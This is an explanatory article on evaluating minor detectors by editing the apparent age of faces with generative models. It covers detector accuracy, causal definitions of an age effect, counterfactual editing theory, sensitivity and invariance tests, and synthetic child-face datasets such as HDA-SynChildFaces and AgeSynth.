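# Testing minor detectors with faces whose age has been edited by AI

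## What a minor detector is and why edited faces are used to test it

A minor detector is software that labels a person in an image as under or over 18. Shops and websites use minor detectors to check customers' ages, AI developers use them to remove pictures of children from training data, and companies that offer image generators use them to block certain requests. Testers usually run a detector on photographs of people of known age and count its mistakes. This measures how often the detector is wrong, but it doesn't show which features of the image led to the answer, so a detector that responds to clothing and not to age can still do well. To check whether a detector responds to how old a face looks, a tester can use a generative model, an AI system that produces images, to make one face look older or younger, and then compare the detector's outputs for the two versions.

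### The usual pipeline and its alternatives

Most minor detectors for images start from faces, according to *A Manually Annotated Image-Caption Dataset for Detecting Children in the Wild* (Kireev, Meier and colleagues, 2025). A face detector finds every face in the image, and a second model estimates an age for each. The minor detector then labels the image as containing a minor if the lowest estimated age is below a threshold, normally 18.

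The rule for turning a detector's output into a label affects its error rates. Amazon Rekognition, a commercial service, returns an age range for each face instead of a single age. Kireev and colleagues tried labeling faces by the lower end of the range and by its midpoint. A face with the range 16 to 24 counts as a minor under the lower-end rule and as an adult under the midpoint rule. On their collection of web images, the lower-end rule found 64.1% of the images with a child and wrongly flagged 5.1% of the images without one. The midpoint rule found 61.0% and wrongly flagged 2.5%.

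A direct classifier outputs the label without first estimating age. In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024) let developers submit a dedicated over-or-under classifier alongside an age estimator. The dedicated classifiers did no better than the estimators with a threshold, even though they were built for the yes-or-no question.

Other detectors use more than the face. One version of MiVOLO, an age estimator, also uses the body. Developers can ask a vision-language model, which accepts an image and a written question, whether the picture contains a child. If an image has a caption, software can search the caption for words such as "toddler" or pass it to a language model. Word searches are crude. For example, a search for "brat" also matches "celebration". Developers can also combine an image detector with a caption detector and flag the picture if either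 one flags it.

### Where companies use them

Age checks have had the most public testing. The software estimates a customer's age from a camera image, and anyone whose estimate is too low has to prove their age another way. The legal age for buying alcohol in Britain is 18, but shops commonly ask for identification from customers who look younger than 25, and software can apply the same margin.

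Training data is filtered for a different reason. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, explain that image generators can combine concepts that appeared separately in their training data. Removing illegal images is therefore not enough, because a model trained on both ordinary pictures of children and adult sexual content may combine the two. Child-safety organisations such as Thorn recommend removing images of children from any dataset that contains adult sexual material, and OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow their recommendations.

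Image generators also need a check when they are used. OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024) describes a direct under-18 classifier for a video generator, which rejected requests to animate a picture of a minor. In OpenAI's test, the classifier flagged 1,555 of 1,589 realistic images of children and 36 of 1,370 realistic images of adults. Its most common false alarms were images of drawn or animated children, which the policy allowed. It flagged 323 of 1,050 of these.

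A few months later OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) introduced a successor with three labels: no photorealistic person, photorealistic adult, and photorealistic child. It found 97% of the photorealistic children, and 80% of the images it labelled "child" did show one. OpenAI had tuned it to label borderline cases as children, so more than a fifth of the photorealistic adults got some other label. By September 2026 the company was relying on a more general tool. Its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a multimodal model that reasons about content policies and checks both uploaded and generated images. The card gives no separate figure for recognising minors.

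### How accurate they are

The largest public tests come from NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which accepts age-estimation algorithms from any developer and runs them on government photographs. Its headline measure is the mean absolute error, the average distance between estimated and true age with the sign ignored:

mean absolute error = (1/n) × Σ |estimated age − true age|

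where n is the number of photographs. In 2014 the best algorithm had an error of 4.3 years. NIST updated its results on 6 November 2026, and Biometric Update's *NIST age estimation results show why rankings change by use case* puts the lowest error at 2.3 years, on about 6.2 million visa photographs of people aged 0 to 90. That algorithm placed 71% of its estimates within three years of the true age. For teenagers aged 13 to 17 a different algorithm led, with an error of 1.45 years.

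Those are good results, but mean absolute error is a poor measure of how well a detector identifies minors. It is averaged over all ages, so better estimates for sixty-year-olds lower it without changing who is classified as under 18. It also ignores whether the estimates are too high or too low. A detector that estimates everybody two years too young and one that estimates everybody two years too old both have a mean absolute error of two years. With a threshold of 18, the first labels every minor correctly but mistakes 18- and 19-year-olds for minors, while the second classifies every 16- and 17-year-old as an adult.

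Real algorithms differ in the same way. A 2025 update of the report by Hanaoka and colleagues lists two, roc-001 and neurotechnology-001, with the same error of 3.2 years on immigration-office photographs of people aged 18 to 24. On photographs of the same type, roc-001 estimated 6.8% of 17-year-olds to be 25 or older, compared with 16.9% for neurotechnology-001. Among 14-year-olds, the shares were 0.4% and 5.8%. For a yes-or-no decision, the useful figure is the share of minors of each age who pass at a stated threshold.

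The best current systems do well by that measure. Biometric Update reports that in November 2026 the leading algorithm estimated 0.2% of underage men and 0.3% of underage women to be 25 or over, using airport photographs with varied lighting and head angles. A weaker algorithm, shufti-001, passed 13.8% of the underage women. The seven-year margin between 18 and 25 also greatly reduces errors. Yoti, a British age-check company, found on its own selfies that raising the threshold from 21 to 25 cut the share of 14- to 17-year-olds who passed from 1.10% to 0.04%.

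A shop can use such a margin because an adult who is wrongly challenged can show ID. Software that sorts web images can't rely on that check, and the images are harder to judge. Kireev and colleagues built the Image-Caption Children in the Wild Dataset (ICCWD) to represent such images. It holds 10,000 captioned pictures of people from the web, 1,675 of them with a child, and includes drawings, statues and bodies without a visible face. When they raised the threshold on Amazon's estimates far enough to find 74.9% of the child images instead of 64.1%, false alarms rose more than fivefold.

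Creţu and colleagues then compared more than 20 detection methods on ICCWD and on 2,000 images from LAION-Face, a collection of web images with detected faces. For each kind of method, the table shows the one that found the most children.

| Test images | Input | Method | Child images found | Other images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICCWD | Caption | DeepSeek-V3 (language model) | 58.8% | 5.9% |
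| ICCWD | Image | LLaVA-7B (vision-language model) | 87.9% | 10.9% |
| ICCWD | Both | LLaVA-7B plus a word search | 93.9% | 35.0% |
| LAION-Face | Caption | DeepSeek-V3 | 67.5% | 7.0% |
| LAION-Face | Image | Amazon Rekognition | 86.1% | 7.1% |
| LAION-Face | Both | Amazon Rekognition plus DeepSeek-V3 | 92.4% | 13.3% |

Despite the 93.9% figure, nearly two thirds of the images this method flagged contained no child, because only about one ICCWD image in six contains a child and the false-alarm rate was 35%. Creţu and colleagues also applied the method to the full web collection behind ICCWD, which has about 2.3 million images. It removed 27.2% of them, although only about 7% show a child. They estimate that it still missed at least 9,800 images of children. These were the best methods of 2025, and newer vision-language models may well do better.

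### Chronological age and apparent age

NIST scores an age estimate against the person's chronological age, the time since birth, as given in a government record. ICCWD has no such records. Two annotators looked at each picture and labelled it "child" if they thought it more likely than not that someone in it was under 18, without looking up who the person was. These labels record apparent age, the age that human observers assign to a person from an image. Kireev and colleagues chose apparent age because many legal definitions of child abuse imagery include it and because a cartoon character has no birth date. The annotators settled on a label for all but 63 of the 10,000 images.

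A detector that labels a youthful 23-year-old as a minor is wrong about chronological age but may be right about apparent age. OpenAI lists younger-looking adults as a known source of false alarms. An alcohol sale depends on the buyer's birth date, and the face is only evidence of it. But if a model edits a photograph of a 40-year-old man to look like a 14-year-old boy, the boy has an apparent age and no chronological age, so a test with edited faces can only measure a detector against apparent age.

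### What a counterfactual pair adds

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 photographs, 500 of minors and 500 of adults, and that 450 of the minors and 10 of the adults wear school uniform. A detector that labels everyone in uniform a minor and everyone else an adult gets 450 minors and 490 adults right, a score of 94%. A second detector that estimates age from the face and ignores clothing might also score 94%. The two scores would be identical, but the uniform detector would miss nearly every minor during the school holidays.

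A tester who suspects that a detector relies on uniforms can add more adults in uniform and more teenagers without one to the sample. This works for a single known cue, but two people also differ in hairstyle, make-up, skin, expression, camera and light, and many of these vary with age. A tester cannot balance a sample for all of them, especially those nobody has noticed. Photographs of one person taken fifteen years apart don't solve the problem, because almost everything except the person's identity changes between them.

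Hanaoka and colleagues compared border photographs of the same travellers with and without eyeglasses. Four of the six algorithms in their first round made larger errors in estimated age when the travellers wore glasses, for both men and women. Glasses do not change a person's age, so the difference must come from how the algorithms respond to the glasses or to something else that differed in the photographs with glasses.

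A counterfactual pair, two images meant to differ in only one stated respect, applies this logic to age. For example, a generative model edits a photograph of a 15-year-old in uniform so that the face looks 40 but the uniform, pose and background stay the same. The detector that relies on the uniform labels both images "minor", while the one that relies on the face changes its answer, which reveals a difference between them that photographs of different people could not.

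A model meant to change only a face's age may also smooth the skin, thicken the hair or soften the light when it makes the face younger. If the detector's label then changes, any of these could be the reason. Some of them are arguably part of looking young, so "age alone" needs a definition. An unchanged label is easier to interpret. If human viewers agree that the edited face looks 40 and the label stays the same, the detector relied on something the edit did not change.

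### The models that make the edits

Most age editing uses one of two families of generative model. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two neural networks trained against each other. The generator turns a vector of random numbers into an image, and the discriminator outputs the probability that an image is a real photograph. Training adjusts the discriminator to tell real photographs from generated images, and adjusts the generator to raise the probability that the discriminator assigns to its images, until the generated faces pass for photographs. The space of input vectors is called the latent space. Nearby vectors give similar faces, so a tester can look for a direction along which faces grow older and move a face's vector that way. To edit an existing photograph, the tester first has to find a vector from which the generator reproduces it, a step called inversion.

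A diffusion model works by removing noise. OpenAI says that Sora starts with something like television static and removes the noise over many steps until a video remains. To train such a model, developers add random noise to real images and teach a network to predict that noise. Subtracting the prediction leaves a slightly cleaner picture. A text-to-image model also receives a written description, so the same starting noise gives different pictures for "a man of 20" and "a man of 60". To edit the age of a face, a tester can add noise to a photograph, or find the noise from which the model would reproduce it, and then have the model remove the noise using a description with a different age. Some newer generators belong to neither family. GPT-4o's image generation is autoregressive, meaning that the model builds an image piece by piece, with each piece depending on those before it.

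### The parts of a detector that a face edit cannot reach

Editing a face tests only the part of a detector that responds to faces. In ICCWD, Amazon's software found no face in 15.5% of the child images, because the child had turned away, was too small in the frame or was a drawing. The age estimator never ran on those pictures, and tests with edited faces can't show how a detector handles them.

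Detectors that combine the face with other evidence need particular care. If a system flags an image whenever either the face or the caption indicates a child, and the caption contains the word "boy", the label stays "minor" however old the edited face looks. A tester who saw only the final label would wrongly conclude that the face estimator does not respond to age. A younger face in the background can have the same effect, because detectors usually label an image by its youngest face. If a detector also considers the body, a face edited to look 12 on the body of a 40-year-old man gives it conflicting evidence, and its output depends partly on how it weighs the two. Results are easiest to interpret when each picture shows one person and has no caption, and when the detector reports the estimated age of each face as well as the label.

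## Deciding what "age alone" means

Suppose a generative model edits a photograph of a 45-year-old woman so that she looks 15. The edit makes her jaw smaller, her skin smoother and her grey hair brown, and it softens the light on her face. Few people would count the light as part of age. The hair is harder to classify, because hair turns grey with age, but many 45-year-old women have no grey hair or dye it.

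A tester has to settle such cases before making any images, because a pair of images can be a good test of one claim and useless for testing another. These are causal claims about what the detector would output if some feature of the picture were different.

### A causal graph for facial age

A causal graph has an arrow from each cause to the things it directly affects. In the graph for facial age, age has arrows to the proportions of the face, the skin and the hair. Each of these has an arrow to the image, and the image has an arrow to the detector's output. Clothing, pose, lighting and camera also have arrows to the image, but age has no arrow to any of them. They are correlated with age only through shared causes, such as the occasion of the photograph. For example, a school photographer uses one lamp, one backdrop and one pose, and almost everyone photographed is under 18. Genes and sex,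 which age does not affect, also have arrows to proportions, skin and hair.

Leaving out the arrow from age to clothing means that a detector gets no credit for recognising school blazers. A graph of everyday life would include that arrow, since children wear school uniform because they are of school age, but a blazer does not make a 40-year-old's face any younger. Hair has to be split in the same way, because greying and thinning are effects of age, while a haircut only correlates with it. Beards don't fit neatly into either group, since puberty makes them possible but people can shave them off, so the tester has to choose how to treat them.

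The most natural definition of "age alone" needs an arrow straight from age to the output, and the graph has none. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) quotes a 1996 US court ruling on job discrimination, which asked whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race, age or sex and "everything else had been the same". That question makes sense for an employer, who can read a birth date on a form. But a detector receives only the image, so if everything in the image stays the same, the output does too, and every detector would show an effect of zero.

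"Age alone" must therefore mean age acting through certain visible features. Statisticians call this a path-specific effect, the part of an effect that follows chosen paths in a causal diagram. *Fair Inference On Outcomes* (2017) defines discrimination in these terms and leaves people to decide which paths are unfair.

### Three effects and what would count against a detector

Let P stand for the proportions of the face, S for skin, H for hair, and C for clothing, pose, lighting and camera. The detector's estimated age is then a function f(P, S, H, C). For the woman of 45 edited to look 15, a tester could measure three different quantities:

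effect of everything age changes in the face = f(P₁₅, S₁₅, H₁₅, C₄₅) − f(P₄₅, S₄₅, H₄₅, C₄₅)

effect of skin only = f(P₄₅, S₁₅, H₄₅, C₄₅) − f(P₄₅, S₄₅, H₄₅, C₄₅)

effect of the correlates = f(P₄₅, S₄₅, H₄₅, C₁₅) − f(P₄₅, S₄₅, H₄₅, C₄₅)

Here C₁₅ means the clothes, pose, lighting and camera typical of pictures of 15-year-olds.

Ordinary photographs of different people mix all of these together. In *Causal Fairness Analysis*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2022) show how to split an observed difference between two groups into a causal effect and a spurious part that comes from shared causes. They then split the causal effect by route. In one example, admission rates for men and women at the University of California, Berkeley, differed by 14%. Gender could have affected admission directly, or through the department each student chose. The gap would be the same size either way, but a judgment of the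 university depends on which explanation is right.

A result can likewise be damning as an answer to one question and harmless as an answer to another.

| Question | The edit changes | The edit preserves | Result that counts against the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the output follow the age of the whole face? | Proportions, skin and hair | Clothing, pose, lighting, camera | Viewers see a far younger face, but the estimate barely moves or rises |
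| How far does the output depend on skin? | Skin | Everything else | Smooth skin alone makes a clearly adult face a "minor", or acne makes a child an "adult" |
| Does the output depend on correlates? | Clothing, pose, lighting or camera | The whole face | The estimate shifts by more than a small margin set in advance |

The question about skin needs the most judgment. Skin is evidence of age, so it is reasonable for a detector to respond to it, though a detector that ignores it may still be accurate. It is a practical weakness if skin outweighs everything else in the face, because make-up and phone beauty filters also smooth skin.

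Route-specific effects do not have to add up to the total. Suppose a detector estimates the woman's age as 44 from her unedited face. The estimate falls to 36 with a 15-year-old's skin alone, 34 with a 15-year-old's proportions alone, and 16 with both. Young skin lowers the estimate by 8 years on an adult-shaped face but by 18 years on a child-shaped one. Pearl gives an extreme example, in which a patient takes aspirin only when given a certain drug, and the drug works only with aspirin. The drug has no direct effect if we hold aspirin at the level the patient takes without the drug, which is none, but it has one if we give the patient aspirin in both conditions. A tester who reports "the effect of skin" should therefore also report the facial proportions at which they measured it.

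In *Adaptation and the perception of facial age*, O'Neil and Webster separated these routes for human viewers by varying either the shape or the texture of a synthetic man's face modelled from age 15 to 65. After viewers looked at an old or a young face for a while, the point at which they began to call the next faces "old" shifted. This happened with shape alone and with texture alone, so people seem to use both.

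### What age does to a face

How much each route should matter depends on the ages involved. Growth in childhood and adolescence mainly changes the shape of a face, while ageing in adulthood mainly changes its skin and soft tissue. In *Face Recognition across Age Progression*, Chellappa and Ramanathan (2006) made this division while working on recognising people from old photographs, and built a separate growth model for young faces.

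*Facial growth and development trajectories based on three-dimensional images* (Zhong, Cui and colleagues, 2024) measured facial growth in 2,112 people of European ancestry aged 3 to 40. Faces grew fastest at age 10 and stopped getting larger after 18. A detector that crops each face and scales it to a standard size loses direct information about this growth but keeps the change in shape. Faces became longer, the area around the nose and upper lip moved forward, and the forehead shrank relative to the rest. In girls the change in shape slowed steadily with age, while boys had a burst of change between 12 and 15. After 22 the changes were small and irregular. These are averages over different people at each age, so an individual may grow quite differently.

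Psychologists found that a single formula captures much of this growth. Pittenger and Shaw (1975), in *Aging faces as viscal-elastic events*, treated a growing head as a flexible object and compared two ways of deforming it, shear and strain. The version that lasted is cardioidal strain, named after the heart-shaped curve it produces. To apply it to a head in profile, measure each point's distance r from a centre inside the head and its angle θ from the vertical, with the crown at 0°. In its revised form the transformation leaves the angle alone and changes the distance to

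r′ = r × [1 + k(1 − cos θ)]

where a larger k means more growth. With k = 0.1 the crown stays where it is, a point level with the centre moves outward by 10%, and a point directly below the centre moves by 20%. The lower face therefore grows relative to the braincase, which is what makes a child's head look older.

*The many facets of shape* (Todd and Petrov, 2022) reviews the evidence on the revised formula, which James Todd worked on. The formula accurately fitted X-rays of the same heads at different ages. Viewers readily saw growth in profiles transformed by the formula, but not in profiles deformed in other ways. They even saw growth when the formula was applied to dogs, monkeys and Volkswagen Beetles. This is good evidence that people can judge youth from shape without cues from skin or hair.

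Adult faces keep changing shape after growth ends, but in a different pattern. The skin loses collagen and the pads of fat under it can shrink, and the bones also lose volume, according to *Insight into age-related changes of the human facial skeleton*. In *The age distribution of facial metrics in two large Korean populations*, Lee, Cha and colleagues (2019) took 15 facial measurements in samples of 1,926 and 5,643 people and found that noses and upper lips tended to be longer in older people.

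An edit from 45 to 15 has to reverse growth as well as smooth the skin. If the editing model only smooths the skin, the result still shows an adult, and a detector that outputs "adult" is right. An edit from 25 to 45 hardly involves growth, so it can't show whether a detector recognises a child's proportions. Faces don't change abruptly at 18, so an edit from 17 to 19 should change the picture very little. A detector that responds with a small change in its estimate is behaving correctly, even if the label stays the same.

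### Why photographs cannot determine the right edit

Pan and Bareinboim (2024), in *Counterfactual Image Editing*, prove that a generative model can almost never learn from photographs and age labels alone how much a given person's hair and skin should change. Images and their labels do not determine how a particular image would look if one feature were different, however many images there are. Models that fit the photographs equally well can therefore produce different edits.

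Their example uses invented figures about grey hair. For simplicity, we call the two groups "young" and "old". In a collection of photographs, 20% of the young people and 40% of the old people have grey hair. We take a young man whose hair is not grey and ask for a picture of him when old. How likely is his hair to have turned grey?

In one model, every person has a 20% chance of grey hair when young and an independent 40% chance when old. The young man's brown hair is the outcome of the first chance and gives no information about the second, so if he is made old, his hair turns grey with probability 0.4.

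In a rival model, age has no effect on hair. Instead, a hidden background factor determines both whether someone is young or old and how likely they are to have grey hair. Editing the man's age does not change this factor, so his hair never turns grey. The two models produce the same collection of photographs, with the same shares of grey hair among young and old, so more photographs of this kind could not help anyone choose between them.

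Knowing that age turns hair grey adds an arrow to the causal graph, which rules out the rival model. But Pan and Bareinboim also prove that the images, the labels and the full graph together are still not enough to determine the answer. Suppose 20% of people have grey hair at any age, and old age gives everyone a further, independent 25% chance of it. The share of old people without grey hair is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, so 40% are grey, as before. Age still affects hair, so this model has the same graph as the one that gave the young man a probability of 0.4, but it gives him 0.25.

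The photographs and the graph do limit what share of young people without grey hair would turn grey if they became old. Out of 100 young people, 80 have no grey hair and 20 do. If all of them became old, 40 would be grey. The share is lowest if the 20 who are already grey stay grey and 20 of the other 80 join them, which gives 20/80 = 0.25. It is highest if all 40 come from the 80, which gives 40/80 = 0.5. Any value between 0.25 and 0.5 fits what we know.

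If we also assume that ageing never turns grey hair back to its earlier colour, the 20 grey-haired people stay grey and the answer is exactly 0.25. The model that gave 0.4 violates this assumption, because in it 12 of those 20 people lose their grey hair as they age. The assumption is sensible, but it comes from knowledge of hair, not from the photographs.

*Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker, 2025) generalises this kind of solution to whole images. It proves that the edited image is unique under certain assumptions, chiefly that no hidden factor connects the edited feature to the rest of the picture and that the edit preserves people's rank order. Roughly, someone whose skin is smoother than their peers' at 20 must still have smoother skin than their peers at 60. Both assumptions are doubtful for faces. Sun and smoking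 age some people faster than others, and in most photo collections age is correlated with gender and with the occasion of the picture.

Unlabelled features cause a similar problem. Suppose half the young people and half the old people in a collection of photographs are smiling. In one of Pan and Bareinboim's models, ageing does not change a person's expression. In another, it makes everyone who was smiling stop and everyone else start. Both fit the photographs perfectly, so a model trained on them could learn either.

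A minor detector can be tested despite much of this uncertainty. The edited picture needs a believable 15-year-old face, even if the woman did not look like that at 15, and some things in the picture must stay the same. The tester has to specify which things, because the training photographs do not determine them.

### Naming the features to preserve

Pan and Bareinboim's partial remedy starts from this choice. The user lists the features that matter, called the care set. A generator must then reproduce the statistics of the real photographs and change the listed features with probabilities inside the limits that the photographs and the graph allow.

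If the list contains only age and gender, a man must remain a man in every edit, because the causal graph has no arrow from age to gender. Hair may change in any way, because it is not on the list. If the user adds hair colour, the generator must give grey hair to between 25% and 50% of the brown-haired young men. An editor that never changes the hair would then fail, even though it makes the smallest change to the picture. Pan and Bareinboim prove that any generator stays within the limits for both gender and hair colour if it fits the photographs and has the correct graph built into it.

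They tried this on CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits in which 71% of the young people are women and 66% of the old people are men. Editing methods without the right causal structure sometimes changed a person's gender when making them older. The new method kept the gender and made grey hair more likely. The evidence on faces consists of example pictures, but the measured comparisons used coloured handwritten digits, for which the correct probabilities were known.

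The remedy is of limited use for testing detectors because it protects only the features on its list, and each of those needs a label in the training data. Labels for gender are common, but few collections label the softness of the light or the distance of the camera. The guarantee also fails if the graph is wrong.

A follow-up gives a useful checklist for any age edit, whichever model makes it. According to Pan and Bareinboim (2025), in *Counterfactual Image Editing with Disentangled Causal Latent Space*, a correct causal edit does three things:

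- it gives the chosen feature its new value;
- it leaves unchanged everything that the feature does not affect;
- it changes everything that the feature does affect, by an amount that the causal model allows.

Common editors fail to change age alone in different ways. Methods that move an image through a generator's latent space often also change features correlated with age, which researchers call entanglement. Text-guided editors are usually designed to preserve everything the user did not mention, so a request for an older man may produce a man with wrinkles and a full head of brown hair. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) calls this second problem non-causal editing, because the effects of age do not carry over to related features.

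The right edit depends on what the tester wants to measure. An edit meant to measure the effect of everything age changes in a face should alter proportions, skin and hair. An edit meant to measure the effect of skin should change only the skin, even if the resulting combination would be rare in real life. A usable specification for the 45-year-old woman might change facial proportions, skin and greying to those of a 15-year-old, and keep sex, skin colour, expression, haircut, clothing, pose, lighting and camera the same. Listing these choices lets readers identify any they disagree with, such as keeping the haircut.

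### Tests of sensitivity and tests of invariance

The specification also determines what the detector should do. In a sensitivity test, the apparent age of the face changes and the output should change with it. In an invariance test, something other than the face's age changes and the output should stay the same. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020) introduced this pair of tests for language software, borrowing the idea from software engineering. For example, replacing one place name with another should not change whether a program rates a review as positive. These tests suit edited faces, which have no chronological age to check against, because they require only an expected relation between two outputs, not a correct answer for each altered input.

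A detector has to pass both invariance and sensitivity tests. If it outputs "minor" for every picture, it passes every invariance test but is useless. A detector that reacts to any disturbance of the image may pass many sensitivity tests, because its output changes whenever somebody edits the face.

*Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) shows how large this second problem can be. The study examined AI models that judge how persuasive an image is and give a written reason. When an editing model altered the visual evidence mentioned in the reason, the judgment shifted in the expected direction 66.7% of the time. Random edits produced such a shift 46.1% of the time, and visible edits designed to leave the persuasiveness unchanged did so 49.1% of the time. The 66.7% figure alone therefore overstates how much the models relied on the evidence they cited, and only the gap of roughly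 18 to 21 percentage points supports the claim that they did. The experimenters first counted shifts of any size, then repeated the main count with a minimum size.

A test of invariance also needs a minimum change that counts as a failure, because almost any edit moves the estimated age by some fraction of a year. *AI Alignment in Medical Imaging* (2025) tests invariance by altering images with a diffusion model and using standard statistical tests to decide whether the predictions differ. A tester of minor detectors also has to consider the age threshold, since a small shift can change a face's label only if its estimated age is close to that threshold.

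The tester can run both kinds of test on the woman whose edit also softened the light. The full edit tests sensitivity, and a second edit that softens the light by the same amount but leaves her looking 45 tests invariance. If the full edit lowers the estimate by 28 years and the softer light alone lowers it by one year, the light is unlikely to explain much of the response, although its effect could be larger on a younger face. If the light alone lowers the estimate by 15 years, the detector has failed the invariance test, and the 28-year drop can't be attributed to her face alone.

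## Choosing the source faces

The choice of source faces, the faces that the model edits, determines which ages a test can cover well, whose consent the tester needs, and which traces of the original age are likely to remain after editing. If a test used only faces like that of the 45-year-old woman made to look 15, we would learn little about the age at which a detector stops labelling people as minors.

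### Why the ages around 18 matter most

If a tester shows every person at 8 and at 40, a detector with any cut-off between those ages gets a perfect score. One that treats everyone over 12 as an adult scores the same as one that treats everyone under 30 as a minor.

FairFace, an age classifier, puts each face in an age group, and one of the groups is 10 to 19. When Creţu and colleagues turned FairFace into a minor detector, they counted that whole group as children. The resulting detector can't separate a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old even when FairFace makes no mistakes, but it could still perfectly separate 8-year-olds from 40-year-olds.

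Ages near the boundary are also harder to estimate. *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Combating Child Labour* (2026) reviews earlier research and concludes that age estimates become much less accurate in adolescence, and that models trained mostly on adults do badly on children. Facial growth is nearly over by 17, so the detector has fewer visible changes to use.

An age range of about 13 to 25 covers most of what a tester needs. In the NIST results, far more 17-year-olds than 14-year-olds passed as 25 or older, so such errors should be fairly rare below 13. The range also includes 21 and 25, the higher thresholds that age checks often use.

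Each age needs many faces because teenagers mature at different rates, and one 17-year-old may look 14 while another looks 22. If a detector labels a share p of n people as minors, the 95% margin of error is roughly

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The margin of error at each age is widest when the detector classifies half the people as minors, which likely happens at ages close to its threshold. With 100 people the margin is about 10 percentage points, and with 400 it is about 5. Showing 400 people at all 13 ages from 13 to 25 gives 5,200 images, but the margin at each age still depends on the 400 people.

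### Real adults, real minors and invented people

| Source faces | What is known about true age | Whose consent | Likely errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real adults made younger | Age in the original photograph | The adult's | Adult proportions, stubble or make-up remain |
| Real minors made older | Age in the original photograph | A parent's, with the child's agreement | Childish proportions, hairstyle or clothes remain |
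| Invented people at several ages | Nothing, since they were never born | Nobody is portrayed, but the generator learned from real people | Faces vary too little or resemble a real person |

Adults are the easiest to recruit. Those aged 18 to 25 suit a boundary test best, because making a 20-year-old look 15 changes the face much less than making a 45-year-old look 15. The consent form should state clearly that the edited pictures will show the person as a child, since people who are happy to lend a portrait may object to that.

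Editing photographs of real minors to make them look older avoids creating new pictures of children, except when the edit is small enough to leave the person under 18. But the tester has to hold photographs of real children, and few collections are available. In *Child face recognition at scale*, Falkenberg, Ottsen and colleagues (2024) report finding no suitable collection for testing face recognition software. The paper's 2023 preprint lists six: three were private, one had not been released, and two that were once public seemed to have disappeared. Two of the six came from the web, and finding a child's photograph there doesn't show that anyone agreed to its use in research.

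Features left over from the source face tend to push the detector towards the source's original age group, so edited adults and edited children tend to produce opposite errors. A tester who can obtain both kinds of source should therefore use both. Suppose human viewers judge both sets of edited faces to be 18 on average, with a similar spread. If the detector labels 30% of the faces made from adults and 70% of those made from children as minors, it is probably responding to something that the edits left behind or added. If the two shares are close, such leftovers are a less likely explanation for the detector's answers.

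Using generated faces of people who don't exist removes the need to find volunteers. It also avoids inversion, the step of reconstructing a real photograph with the generator, which can change the face. In *Identity-Preserving Aging and De-Aging of Faces in the StyleGAN Latent Space*, Luevano, Korshunov and Marcel (2025) passed real photographs through a GAN without editing age, and an automatic age estimator gave the reconstructions lower ages than the people's recorded ages.

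An invented face can still closely resemble a real one. *Mitigating Longitudinal Performance Degradation in Child Face Recognition Using Synthetic Data* (2026) generated children's faces and used a commercial face matcher to compare each one with the real children in the training data. It discarded close matches and badly formed faces, leaving 3,500. A tester who uses invented children should run the same check where the training photographs are available, though it can't show whether the people in them consented to the training.

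### HDA-SynChildFaces

Falkenberg and colleagues made HDA-SynChildFaces, a collection of 1,652 invented people, because real photographs were in short supply. Each person appears as an adult aged 20 or over and in five younger age groups: 1–4, 4–7, 7–10, 10–13 and 13–16.

The source faces were first sampled from StyleGAN3, a GAN that produces realistic portraits. An age estimator rejected faces that looked too young, and a second program scored each image's quality from 0 to 1 so that poor ones could be removed. A classifier then assigned each face to one of six racial groups. To balance the groups, a random face from the largest group was edited to belong to the smallest, and this was repeated until all the groups were equal in size.

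To turn the adults into children, they moved each face's latent vector in a direction associated with looking younger. They then made 18 variations of every version by changing the pose, expression, lighting and image compression. The total is

1,652 people × 6 age groups × (1 original + 18 variations) = 188,328 images

Some edits changed a face so much that it no longer looked human. To find these faces, Falkenberg and colleagues mapped 300,000 of the generator's latent vectors onto the two dimensions along which they varied most, and removed edited faces that landed too far from the centre. This caught most of the bad edits. But it only measures whether a face is unusual for the generator, so it can miss an ordinary face that looks 19 but is labelled 13–16. The researchers report no independent check of the edited ages, by human viewers or otherwise, and no comparison with a set of real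 children's faces.

The collection was built to test face recognition, which means deciding whether two pictures show the same person. When the recogniser MagFace was set to wrongly match different people 0.1% of the time, it missed 0.04% of true matches among the adults and 2.49% among the 1–4 age group. Studies of real children have also found that recognition is harder at young ages. That agreement is encouraging for recognition work, but it isn't evidence that each face looks its labelled age.

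The larger problem for testing a minor detector is that the collection has no faces labelled 17, 18 or 19. A tester can use it to check whether a detector responds when an adult's face is edited to look about 10. The tester could add faces of the missing ages with the same method, provided that human viewers then judged the ages of the new faces.

AgeSynth, released by Luevano and colleagues, is larger and closer to the purpose. It shows 20,000 invented people at 10 ages each, and testing age-check systems is one of its intended uses. The researchers derived their direction for age from 1,336 photographs of real people, half under 18 and half over 25. The photographs include nobody between 18 and 25, so edits on the adult side of the boundary rely on the assumption that faces change smoothly between the two groups. The researchers also used an automatic age estimator to set how far to edit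 a face to reach a chosen age, so a face made to look 17 is one that the estimator would be expected to estimate as 17.

Licences may prevent a company from using either collection to test its own product. The German research group da/sec offers HDA-SynChildFaces to researchers but prohibits commercial use, according to its *HDA Synthetic Children Face Database* page. The Swiss institute Idiap allows AgeSynth to be used only for non-commercial research and education.

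### Balancing sex, skin tone and ancestry

A generator reproduces the imbalances of the photographs it learned from. Falkenberg and colleagues drew 3,510 faces from StyleGAN3, and their classifier labelled 70% as white and 0.5%, or about 18 faces, as Black. An equal share for each of six groups would be 585 faces, so about 97% of the Black faces in the balanced sample must have started as faces the classifier put in another group.

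This is a serious drawback for a test of age, because the edit that changed a face's apparent race may also have changed how old it looked, or left traces that affect the later age edit. This would happen far more often in some groups than in others. A tester could instead keep sampling until enough faces from each group appear. At a rate of 0.5%, finding 585 Black faces would take about 117,000 samples. That is feasible, since Falkenberg and colleagues generated 500,000 images just to find their editing directions.

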